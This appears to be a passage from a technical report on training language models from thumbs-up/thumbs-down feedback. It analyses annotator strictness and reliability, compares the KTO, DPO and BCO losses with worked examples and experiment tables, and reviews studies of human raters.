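Every set of m replies has the same factor exp(−mτ_a), so the threshold cancels. *Identification and Estimation of Average Causal Effects in Fixed Effects Logit Models* (2021) shows that this kind of conditioning identifies the common coefficients even if the personal effects are related to the other variables in an unknown way. The result is therefore not biased if strict annotators mostly judge better replies.

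The method can also tolerate some selective clicking. If a user is three times as likely to click when annoyed as when pleased, the odds of a thumbs-up fall by a factor of three for every reply, and this factor cancels along with the threshold. It would not cancel if annoyed users clicked after short replies but left without clicking after long ones.

An annotator who always gives the same label adds nothing to the conditional likelihood. If m is 0 or k, only one set is possible, so its probability is 1 whatever the rewards are. In the example with two replies, 76% of annotators give both the same label. Of the remaining 24%, 73% favour the better reply, which gives the correct reward gap of 1.

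The discarded labels are informative about whether people are satisfied. A service whose users approve of nearly everything can have the same split pairs as one whose users reject nearly everything. Conditioning therefore loses the overall level of approval, which is the only information single labels provide that comparisons don't.

For two labels on the same prompt, replacing r with the implicit reward in the conditional likelihood gives the DPO loss. If the labels are on different prompts, the method still works for a separate reward model as long as the annotator's threshold is the same on both. It doesn't work for a language model trained through its implicit reward, because the two prompts have different partition functions, which don't cancel. This seriously limits the method's use with feedback buttons, since users probably rarely rate two replies to the same prompt.

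The exact cancellation also depends on the logistic curve. *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* cites a result by Chamberlain (2010) that, in the simplest case with two observations per person, only the logit model allows an estimate whose error shrinks at the usual rate, with the square root of the sample size. As our own example, suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and two replies have rewards 1 and 0. An annotator with a threshold of 0.5 favours the better reply in 83% of split pairs, while one with a threshold of 2 favours it in 89%, so the threshold does not cancel.

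A five-point rating has four cut-offs, while thumbs-up/thumbs-down feedback has one. The ordered logit model gives the probability of a rating above level k as σ(r − ζ_k), where ζ_k is the cut-off between levels k and k + 1. Adding τ_a to every cut-off shifts the scale for annotator a. If a lenient annotator would give almost every reply a thumbs-up, the difference between four and five stars may still show which replies they prefer. In the example, lenient annotators give just one of the two replies a thumbs-up 16% of the time. If they also have a cut-off at 1 for the top rating, they put the two replies on different sides of it 50% of the time.

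*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fits cut-offs for reward models to graded comparisons such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Developers had previously chosen such numbers by hand. For example, Meta's Llama 2 used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four strengths of preference. One of the paper's proposed losses adds up a logistic loss for every cut-off, much as BCO's loss compares a response with a phantom. On new data, the paper's models predict the strength of preference to within one level about 85% of the time.

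The model's cut-offs apply to the difference between two rewards, so an annotator's general strictness cancels out. Annotators may still differ in how large a difference they call "significant", but the model fits one set of cut-offs for everyone.

### Threshold, slope, reliability and taste

Annotators can differ in ways other than strictness. A more general model gives each annotator a slope α_a as well as a threshold:

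P(thumbs-up) = σ( α_a( r − τ_a ) ).

A higher slope means that the annotator's approval depends more sharply on quality. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* uses this model with grading criteria in place of annotators, and calls the threshold "difficulty" and the slope "discrimination". If every slope is 1, the model becomes the Rasch model.

An annotator can also be unreliable, for instance by sometimes pressing the wrong button. Finally, annotators can differ in taste, so each has their own reward r_a(x,y). Only a difference in taste changes which response is better for an annotator, so strict, insensitive and careless annotators may all agree on the best response.

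A developer can't tell these explanations apart using pooled labels. In each row of the table (own example), the first reply gets 50% thumbs-up and the second gets 61%. Every threshold is 0 except in the first row. The last three columns show what a developer would find with more data.

| Explanation | Second reply has the only thumbs-up, among split pairs | Same annotator gives the second reply the same label twice | Thumbs-up for a reply that everyone values at 6 |
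|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: half at −2, half at 2 | 73% | 76% | 99% |
| Slope: 0.45 for everyone | 61% | 52% | 94% |
| Reliability: annotators press the wrong button 26% of the time | 61% | 52% | 74% |
| Taste: for 26% of annotators, the second reply has reward −1 instead of 1 | 61% | 61% | over 99% |

To tell the four apart, the developer needs several labels from each annotator, some repeat labels by the same annotator on the same reply, and some replies whose quality is not in doubt. The repeats are useful only if annotators have forgotten their first answer.

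*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) shows that correlation with human scores can hide large differences in threshold. It compares language models that score student essays, including essays from ENEM, a Brazilian national exam with scores from 0 to 1,000. Relative to human raters, the models' average severity ranged from 30 points too generous to 189 points too harsh, but their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. If those offsets were constant and the pass mark were 600, an essay that human raters scored at 700 would pass with the most generous model and fail with the harshest. An exploratory analysis suggests that severity instead varies with the quality of the essay, in which case a single τ_a per judge would not be enough.

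Raters' slopes are hard to separate from how they use the scale. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) notes that some raters may use only the ends of a rating scale while others cluster around a few scores. Neither habit shows whether a rater notices how serious a safety violation is. The paper instead tests whether a higher score from a rater goes with a higher chance that the true severity is above any given level.

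Models of reliability usually assume that there is a right answer. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how often each annotator reports each possible preference given a hidden true preference. They then give more weight in DPO to pairs on which reliable annotators agree, so a 3-to-2 vote counts for less than a 5-to-0 vote. They use comparisons, in which each annotator's strictness cancels out. With single labels, the same approach could make strict annotators look unreliable. In the threshold example, most annotators approve the reply with reward 1, but strict annotators reject it 73% of the time. A single reliability score would rate the strict annotators lower, although they rank replies as well as anyone else.

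*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) also lets α_a be negative. Its method, for robots that learn from several experts' comparisons, reverses the feedback of any expert who consistently disagrees with the learned reward. It recovers the right direction in about 99% of synthetic tests where most experts are reliable. Without a reliable majority the direction is ambiguous, because changing the sign of every reward and every α_a leaves the predictions unchanged. Reversing the feedback recovers useful information if the disagreement is sabotage, but if it is sincere taste, the method counts a person's dislike of a response as evidence for that response.

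*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) models each user's reward as a weighted sum of features that all users share, and can learn a new user's weights from a few examples. In the paper's example, 51% of users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of users unhappy, so a model that can tell users apart does better.

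For a fixed number of comparisons, their error bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater. This doesn't carry over to single labels, because one comparison is enough to cancel a rater's threshold but one thumbs-up is not. A developer who collects thumbs therefore has to balance more people against more labels from each. The model itself would be easy to adapt by adding a feature that is always 1, with weight −τ_a, which cancels in comparisons.

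When tastes differ, random assignment no longer guarantees that thumbs-up rates put replies in the right order, and which reply gets more thumbs-up can depend on the threshold. Suppose reply A has reward 3 for 60% of users and −1 for the rest, while reply B has reward 1 for everyone (an example made up for this report). If everyone's threshold is 0, B gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time and A 68%. If everyone's threshold is 2, A gets one 46% of the time and B 27%. Raising the threshold shifts the advantage from the reply that nobody minds to the one that many people love. In direct comparisons, A wins 58% of the time whatever the thresholds are.

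### Anonymous annotators

Several recent papers are about what a developer can learn from data that don't show which annotator gave which answer. They mostly cover comparisons, so their results don't transfer directly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices show how often people choose each response but not why they disagree. An even split could mean that everyone is unsure, that two groups have firm and opposite preferences, or that nobody has a preference and the interface forced them to pick. Asking the same annotator twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, and letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference. Both methods need extra data, and asking twice also requires the developer to link two answers to one person. Their tests use only synthetic data.

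Part of this argument also applies to single labels. Two different annotators disagree about a reply with probability 2P(1 − P), and one annotator who labels it twice gives different labels with an average probability of 2 × the average of p_a(1 − p_a). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the slope of the pooled log-odds from the formula above. At a reward of 0 in the threshold example, these probabilities are 50% and 21%, and their ratio is 0.42. A developer could therefore measure the flattening from a modest number of repeated labels, provided that annotators differ only in threshold. In comparisons, lasting disagreement about which response is better points to taste because the threshold has cancelled, but in single labels lasting disagreement could come from either taste or thresholds.

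*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average strength of people's preferences, which anonymous choices alone don't reveal. For example (not from the paper), suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 units of reward and 40% prefer B by 4. A wins 54% of the choices, although B's average reward is 0.4 higher. The paper uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. People with stronger preferences decide faster, so response times provide the missing information. The method recovers the average even if each person makes only one choice, but it assumes that everyone shares the same boundary. A similar method for thumbs would also have to account for reading time and each person's threshold, which the paper doesn't attempt.

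*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), cites other researchers' result that comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. The survey doesn't include a proof or the detailed assumptions, so it is hard to judge how far the result applies.

For binary labels, the closest result is in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). It treats the quality of a response as normally distributed, with a mean r and a standard deviation s that can both depend on the response. Comparisons can't determine both numbers, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged. Two binary labels can, if they record whether the quality is above each of two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the standard normal distribution reaches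 the two observed shares. Then

z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s,

which gives s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁. If the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 84% of labels put a response above the first and 50% above the second, then s and r are both 2.

The two-threshold formula doesn't require annotator IDs, but it assumes that everyone uses the same two thresholds. If both thresholds instead vary between annotators, each normally distributed with standard deviation t, the formula still gives the right mean, but the fitted standard deviation rises from s to √(s² + t²). Ordinary feedback buttons have only one threshold, which the service never defines. To use the formula, a developer would have to show annotators two fixed reference answers or describe two standards precisely.

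### Contradictory preferences in KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a theorem about disagreement, their Theorem 4.3, that might seem to make KTO safe for mixed thresholds. It concerns one prompt with only two possible responses, y_a and y_b. A share p of the comparisons, more than half, favours y_a, and the rest favour y_b. The optimal DPO policy then satisfies

π(y_a)/π(y_b) = [ p/(1 − p) ]^(1/β) · π_ref(y_a)/π_ref(y_b).

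A model trained with DPO will still favour y_b if the reference model favours it strongly enough. For example, if 60% of comparisons favour y_a, the reference model produces y_a 20% of the time, and β is 1, then DPO raises that share to only 27%. KTO uses the same comparisons, but splits each pair into one good and one bad example. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that, with equal weights on good and bad labels, the KTO update always makes y_a more likely relative to y_b.

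The theorem compares the end point of DPO with the direction of a KTO update. DPO's first update from the reference model also favours y_a, but DPO stops where the preferences balance the penalty for leaving the reference model, whereas KTO keeps pushing towards the majority's choice, though more and more weakly. The DPO result depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, the value that Ethayarajh and colleagues use for both methods, DPO would raise the share of y_a from 20% to 94% in the same example.

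Siding with the majority may not always be right, either. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as those that give priority to the worst-off. The majority's choice is a good guide when the minority made mistakes, but KTO also ignores the minority's preferences when their tastes differ.

The theorem does not involve thresholds, and differing thresholds could not produce its data. When annotators who share one reward compare two responses, their thresholds cancel, though noise may still make them contradict each other. In broken pairs, the two responses' shares of good labels also add up to one, so if one is above half, the other is below. With genuine labels, both can be above half. In the earlier spreadsheet example with a threshold of 0, 95% of people approve the full reply and 73% approve the terse one, so KTO's objective favors raising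 both.

The two probabilities must sum to one, so the result depends on where the model starts. Suppose the reference model already writes the full reply 80% of the time, and both replies have the same number of labels. By the two-response calculation in the theorem's proof, the first push towards each reply is proportional to its margin of thumbs-up over thumbs-down times the probability of the other reply. That gives 0.91 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the full reply and 0.46 × 0.8 = 0.37 for the terse one, so the first KTO update makes the full reply less likely even though it is the better one.

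KTO does even worse if strict annotators mostly judge the better reply. If the better reply gets 41% thumbs-up and the worse one gets 73%, KTO pushes the better reply down and the worse one up, because it pushes down any reply with mostly thumbs-down ratings, regardless of who gave them.

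## What training experiments show

Ethayarajh and colleagues, Jung and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all trained models on binary labels that they made from comparisons or ratings. None of the labels came from users pressing a feedback button, so the results are better evidence about loss functions than about how people use thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The results are also getting old. All the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest had 30 billion parameters.

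### Where the labels came from

| Experiment | Data | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| KTO (2024) | Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant, SHP, UltraFeedback | Broken pairs |
| Classifier reward models (2024) | Prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets | Broken pairs from simulated annotators |
| BCO, 2024 version | UltraFeedback | Ratings: 5 is good, anything lower is bad |
| BCO, 2025 version | UltraFeedback, Capybara | Broken pairs |
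| BCO, 2025 version | HelpSteer2 | Ratings: 4 is good, 3 or below is bad |

In a broken pair, the standard for each response is the other response. With ratings, the standard is a single threshold that the experimenter chooses and applies to every prompt and rater. If some raters are stricter than others, their scores reflect both strictness and quality, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

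These experiments therefore can't show what happens if τ differs between prompts or annotators. A constant τ also makes BCO's task easier, because the correct offset can then vary between prompts only through the partition function.

Researchers could test varying thresholds with the same data by setting the threshold at 4 for half of the HelpSteer2 prompts and at 3 for the other half, then comparing the trained model with one trained on a uniform threshold. They could also simulate annotators of differing strictness by giving each one a threshold and having it label responses to many prompts.

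### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared the methods on Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion. They trained the models on a mixture of three preference datasets, Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's response was better than the dataset response that SFT would have used as its target.

When both methods followed SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

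Some of KTO's lead over DPO without SFT may be due to length. Without SFT, DPO models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO models kept their responses at about the original length. GPT-4 judged the responses on conciseness as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, so the rambling could have counted against DPO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested a simpler method in the same paper. They gave every winner a reward of +1 and every loser a reward of −1, then trained with an offline version of PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. This did surprisingly well, matching DPO on every model except Llama-30B, although it was sensitive to its settings. The PPO loss doesn't have the form of a Bradley-Terry comparison, so good results on pairs split into separate labels are weak evidence that a loss must treat a label as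 a hidden comparison.

The largest differences came from a second set of experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues started with Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the UltraChat dataset, and trained it for one pass through UltraFeedback. GSM8K consists of math word problems, BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model prefers a model's responses to a baseline's.

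| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| KTO, z0 fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO with a log-sigmoid loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.4 |

The GSM8K scores in these experiments are all multiples of half a point, so the test probably had 200 problems. If it did, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 5 points. KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the 4-point drop from removing z0 could be.

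For the one-response runs, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept either the winner or the loser from each pair, which halved the data, and KTO still beat DPO. They did the same with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, where keeping one response per prompt cut the training data by 72%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's responses beat the SFT targets 60.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 63.1% for KTO with one response per prompt. The 90% intervals extend nearly 4 points either side, which is too wide to rank the three models.

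When a developer discards one response from a pair, the label on the other still reflects which of the two was preferred, so it isn't a genuine thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The runs show that KTO doesn't need both responses from a comparison, but they don't show how well it would work with labels from people who judged each response alone.

Human judges gave KTO a clearer lead over DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, then had workers at an annotation service compare the OpenAssistant models' responses with the SFT targets on the remaining 214 prompts. KTO won 72.9% of its comparisons and DPO 62.1%, a significant difference. The workers agreed with GPT-4 on only about two-thirds of individual judgements, so small differences between methods in GPT-4's win rates may not reflect what people prefer.

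To test unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B. When there was one good example for every ten bad ones, they gave each good example a weight of 13.33 and each bad one a weight of 1. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full data, but DPO was fairly easy to beat at that size. In their earlier tests, DPO had given models of up to 7 billion parameters almost no gain over SFT.

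They also tried KTO with no bad examples. The average benchmark score was 29.6 with β at 0.01 and 31.1 with β at 0.1, compared with 29.7 for SFT on the same responses. Training on a feedback log that contained only thumbs-up would therefore have roughly the same effect as imitation. BCO's shift would be undefined for such a log because it needs an average over thumbs-down responses.

### BCO with mismatched prompts

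In the 2024 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues tested whether BCO still works when the good and bad labels come from different prompts. They varied the share of prompts that had both labels, and compared KTO, BCO with the density-ratio weights, and BCO without them. On FLAN tasks, when 25% of prompts had both labels, KTO and unweighted BCO did worse than the SFT model they had started from, while weighted BCO did better than it.

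That result fits the theory, since FLAN prompts appeared mostly with bad labels and the weights correct for this. The results on ShareGPT, a source of chat prompts, are harder to explain. The weights helped most there when more prompts had both labels, which should have left less of a mismatch to correct.

Jung and colleagues also measured the shift and the weights separately. They fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on UltraFeedback ratings of GPT-3.5-turbo's responses and counted how often the trained model's responses beat GPT-3.5-turbo's.

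| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| BCE with no shift | 12.18% |
| BCE with the shift | 13.75% |
| BCE with the weights | 14.84% |
| BCO with both | 16.16% |

Each part seems to help, but the differences are small. If the methods' wins were independent, distinguishing 12.18% from 13.75% at two standard errors would take about 3,700 test prompts per method, and distinguishing the first and last rows would take about 600. Jung and colleagues also report that estimating the weights with one logistic regression instead of eight lowered the win rate to 14.60%. The paper's text gives different figures for that comparison, 21.59% and 25.09%, perhaps because it counts ties differently.

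Results from two other weighting schemes make it less clear why the weights work. One scheme weighted each prompt by the entropy of its predicted label, which is highest when thumbs-up and thumbs-down are equally likely. This doesn't generally make the two sets of prompts match, but it still beat both KTO and unweighted BCO. The other scheme weighted the good examples to match the prompts of the bad ones, instead of the reverse. In theory, that should remove the mismatch just as well. It gave the best results against Llama-2-7b-chat, but did worse than using no weights against GPT-3.5-turbo. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to prompts whose label is easy to predict, rather than from matching the distributions exactly.

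### BCO on preference pairs

For the 2025 version, Jung and colleagues dropped the weights and used newer models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses, then applied DPO, KTO, BCO or BCE without a shift. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the chosen responses in the test set, and each experiment used three random seeds.

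On the split pairs from UltraFeedback and Capybara, plain BCE beat SFT with every model but did worse than DPO. KTO also beat SFT and fell short of DPO in most cases. With the shift added, BCE did about as well as DPO. BCO scored higher than DPO with the two larger models on UltraFeedback, but the difference was not significant.

Jung and colleagues credit the improvement to a smaller error term in the bound, but the size of each loss's gradient on the two responses explains it more directly.

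In an example made up for this report, training has moved the model away from the reference, so a good response has an implicit reward of −1 and a bad one −3. BCO's shift for this pair is −2, while KTO's reference point is stuck at 0.

| Loss | Upward push on the good response | Downward push on the bad response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BCO, shift −2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| BCE, shift 0 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
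| KTO, z0 = 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

DPO and BCO push equally hard on the good and bad responses. With a baseline of 0, BCE pushes almost entirely on the good response, to bring its score back above zero. It barely pushes on the bad response because that score is already well below zero. KTO does the same to a lesser degree. This would explain why plain BCE and KTO stayed closer to the reference model than BCO and DPO did in the Capybara run.

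Researchers should compare win rates at equal KL divergence from the reference, because a model that stays close to it could move further with a smaller β or more training. Otherwise, a gain attributed to the shift could come partly from moving further.

### BCO on ratings

BCO's best results were on the HelpSteer2 dataset, where it beat DPO with all four models. KTO beat DPO there only with the two smaller models. Jung and colleagues describe HelpSteer2 as close to real-world data because most of its prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations. However, annotators supplied the scores, not the users who wrote the prompts.

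For DPO, Jung and colleagues paired the two responses to each prompt and dropped pairs with equal scores. They used the same prompts for BCO and KTO, which gave 14,442 binary labels, 38.65% of them good. The binary data are therefore close to broken pairs. Only responses with the top score of 4 were labeled good, so two good responses to one prompt would have tied, and no remaining prompt has more than one good label.

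The 14,442 labels cover 7,221 prompts, and the good labels, about 5,582 of them, must all belong to different prompts. So on 77% of the prompts, the winner has a good label and the loser has a bad one, as in a broken pair. On the other 23%, about 1,639 prompts, both responses have bad labels.

The methods therefore received different information on only 23% of the prompts, where DPO still learned a preference but BCO learned that both responses were bad. If this is why BCO won, the experiment is evidence that single labels can provide information that comparisons leave out. Training both methods on only the other 77% would test this. If BCO's lead disappeared, the prompts with two bad labels probably caused it, but if the lead remained, the loss or its settings would be the more likely cause.

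The prompts with two bad labels supply 37% of all the bad labels and none of the good ones. The 2024 weights were meant to correct this kind of mismatch, yet BCO beat DPO without them. A moderate mismatch evidently doesn't always do harm, at least with a single cut-off.

### The dispute over the log-sigmoid loss

BCO's loss includes a logarithm and KTO's doesn't, and the two papers seem to disagree about which is better. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's loss with the log-sigmoid form, scores fell from 52.6 to 43.2 on BBH and from 53.5 to 42.5 on GSM8K. But Jung and colleagues report that their log-sigmoid loss does better than KTO.

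But the log-sigmoid run of Ethayarajh and colleagues is not BCO, because it kept KTO's reference point. The two papers together tested five of the six combinations of loss and baseline:

| Baseline | KTO's sigmoid loss | Log-sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Jung and colleagues (plain BCE) |
| KTO's clamped estimate | Both groups (KTO) | Ethayarajh and colleagues |
| BCO's midpoint | Neither group | Jung and colleagues (BCO) |

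The two findings may be compatible. The log-sigmoid loss reacts more strongly to a poor baseline (see the table of pushes above), so it might do badly with KTO's reference point and well with BCO's shift. Neither group tested this by changing only the baseline from KTO's to BCO's.

The benchmark scores suggest another way to reconcile the papers. In the experiments of Ethayarajh and colleagues, the log-sigmoid version scored almost the same as DPO: 42.5 against 40.0 on GSM8K, 43.2 against 44.1 on BBH, 7.4 against 7.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and 36.4 against 36.1 on average. Jung and colleagues also found that their log-sigmoid loss performs about as well as DPO on broken pairs. Both results are what one might hope for given the BCO bound. The papers disagree mainly about whether KTO is better or worse than DPO.

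This agreement is suggestive, but DPO and the log-sigmoid version also scored close to the SFT model, which averaged 35.9. They may have similar scores because neither method changed the model much.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is one of several possible reasons why KTO did so much better in one paper than in the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with DPO's default of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The 2024 version of the BCO paper used 10⁻⁶ for every method, and the 2025 version also kept the settings the same across methods, so KTO may have trained too slowly in the BCO experiments.

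However, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for KTO in their comparisons, and KTO still did better. A low learning rate could have reduced KTO's scores in both papers, but it can't by itself explain why the order changed.

The difference in starting models seems a more promising explanation. Jung and colleagues used models already trained to imitate the chosen responses, while Zephyr-β-SFT was trained on UltraChat and not on the UltraFeedback responses. A model already trained on the good responses mostly still has to learn what is wrong with the bad ones, and a baseline stuck at zero weakens that part of the training.

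Losing the reference point probably does not explain the reversal by itself. In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO with z0 fixed at 0 still averaged 38.1, 2 points above DPO. The effect would have to come from combining a zero baseline with a model that had already seen the good responses.

The tests also differed. Jung and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o's preferences, while the largest differences in the KTO paper are on GSM8K and BBH, where answers are either right or wrong. Scores on such tests can change for reasons that have little to do with how well a model follows preferences. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the curve from KTO's loss, the model's BBH score fell sharply to 6.1, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.3, still above DPO's. But the choice of test can't fully explain the papers' different results, because ordinary KTO also beat DPO on AlpacaEval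 2.

BBH scores are sensitive to smaller changes too. Raising the weight on good examples from 1 to 1.33 lowered KTO's BBH score from 52.6 to 45.4, which is most of the drop from switching to the log-sigmoid loss. On GSM8K, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score from 53.5 to 45.0. Ethayarajh and colleagues report one setting for the log-sigmoid version and several for standard KTO, so the log-sigmoid version might have scored higher with tuning.

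The best way to settle the dispute would be to run all six combinations of loss and baseline from two starting models, one trained on the chosen responses and one not, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. Until then, the KTO ablation is evidence only against one log-sigmoid loss with one baseline and one set of hyperparameters, not against BCO.

### Classifiers and Bradley-Terry reward models

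Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in separate reward models, which avoids the partition function. They used three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without SFT, to write ten responses to every training prompt. An existing reward model, which they call the golden reward model, provided the "true" reward of each response. Simulated annotators then compared pairs of responses and made more mistakes when the two rewards were close.

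Sun and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on the comparisons and classifiers on the broken pairs. Both types took numerical representations of the text from Gemma 2B as input. They used small neural networks for both types and also trained classifiers with LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. To test each reward model, they had it choose the best of 500 responses to a new prompt and looked up the chosen response's golden reward. They did over 12,000 runs, varying the data, annotator noise and random seeds.

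The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley-Terry models. With 40,000 comparisons and error rates from 5% to 38%, the classifiers' performance fell less as annotators made more mistakes, though the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At the default noise level, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

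The comparison between the two neural networks best shows the effect of the loss, because any lead for LightGBM could come from its decision trees instead. Sun and colleagues also used one default configuration for each type of model. This makes the runs easy to compare, but the Bradley-Terry models might have performed better under noise with a different network size or length of training.

The simulated annotators chose the better response with probability σ(β · difference in reward), where β here measures the annotator's accuracy. This is the Bradley-Terry model with rescaled rewards, so the Bradley-Terry loss had the correct form in every run, and a poor description of the annotators can't explain the classifiers' success. The classifiers must have done better because of how they learned from limited, noisy data.

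The test also favored classifiers, because picking the best of 500 responses to one prompt requires only ranking them correctly, not estimating the reward differences between them. The large number of runs doesn't remove this limitation, because every run used the same kind of test.

In another set of runs, the annotators compared responses to different prompts. The resulting reward models did better than those trained on comparisons within a prompt, and the gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. When Sun and colleagues chose the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model. Comparing across prompts made little difference when they chose the best and worst of the ten instead. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones, so pairs this similar may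 be common in practice.

The benefit is less certain for human annotators. Mistakes in the simulation depend only on the difference in reward, so comparing a recipe with a medical answer is no harder than comparing two recipes with the same difference in reward. The simulation also treats the golden model's rewards as comparable between prompts. If that model was trained on comparisons within prompts, the simulated annotators would be reporting differences between prompts that no person had judged.

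## What studies of human raters show

Experimenters set a simulated annotator's threshold, but with human raters they can test whether the threshold model holds. If it does, some raters should be more lenient than others in everything they judge. A person who rates responses singly and also compares them should rank them in the same order both ways, apart from noise. Each person's threshold should also stay constant while they work.

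Studies provide good evidence that people differ in leniency. They provide less evidence on the other two predictions, and some of it counts against a fixed threshold.

### Leniency

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected both ratings and comparisons of 150 Chinese paintings from 15 experts affiliated with fine-arts academies. Five experts judged 50 flower-and-bird paintings, five judged 50 landscapes and five judged 50 figure paintings. Each expert scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, the experts compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

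The experts used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The expert at 81% used the scale almost like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The study didn't collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, though, and the average scores alone don't determine how often each expert would have approved. As an illustration that isn't from the study, suppose a score of 4 or 5 counts as a thumbs-up. The expert with an average of 2.30 could then approve anywhere from 0% to 43% of the paintings, and the expert with an average of 3.65 anywhere from 33% to 88%, so the expert with the lower average could approve more. If both experts' scores instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a thumbs-up requires at least 3.5, the shares are 12% and 56%.

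Part of the range may come from the paintings. Each panel rated a different category, so if the figure paintings were worse than the landscapes, their judges would have lower averages without being stricter. But Zhao and colleagues had tried to give the experts a common standard. Before rating, each expert studied reference paintings that illustrated the score levels for their category, and could look at them again throughout. The two-threshold formula requires all annotators to have the same two thresholds, and if experts still differ this much with reference paintings, showing annotators two reference answers may not achieve that.

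Zhao and colleagues also turned each expert's judgements into a ranking of the paintings and measured how far, on average, a painting was from its place in the panel's joint ranking. The average error was 6.64 places out of 50 with ratings and 5.38 with comparisons. The error also varied more from expert to expert with ratings (standard deviation 1.34) than with comparisons (0.99).

A constant difference in leniency can't explain these errors, because an expert who adds a point to every score doesn't change their own ranking. The coarse scale is a more likely cause, because sorting 50 paintings into five scores leaves many of them tied, especially if an expert mostly uses two of the five. Effort may matter too, since the experts spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 on comparisons. A threshold that shifted during the rating session would also scramble the order, but the rank errors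 alone aren't enough to distinguish this from the other causes.

Zhao and colleagues converted the experts' ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs of paintings. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of the pairs when their choices were derived from ratings, compared with 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. The conversion puts the two kinds of judgement in the same units, but it doesn't remove the ties or the difference in effort.

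The comparisons may have had their own bias. Every expert chose the painting labelled A more than half the time, with rates from 52.8% to 70.0%. If the labels were assigned at random, the experts favoured one side of the screen, and a model with only rewards and thresholds does not account for that preference.

The study therefore supports the idea that thresholds differ between people, but it provides little evidence on whether each person's threshold is fixed. Its design could help answer that, because each expert rated 10 paintings twice and judged 30 pairs twice. Experts gave the same answer on 78% to 93% of the repeated pairs. The repeated ratings would be more informative, because they would show any change in strictness.

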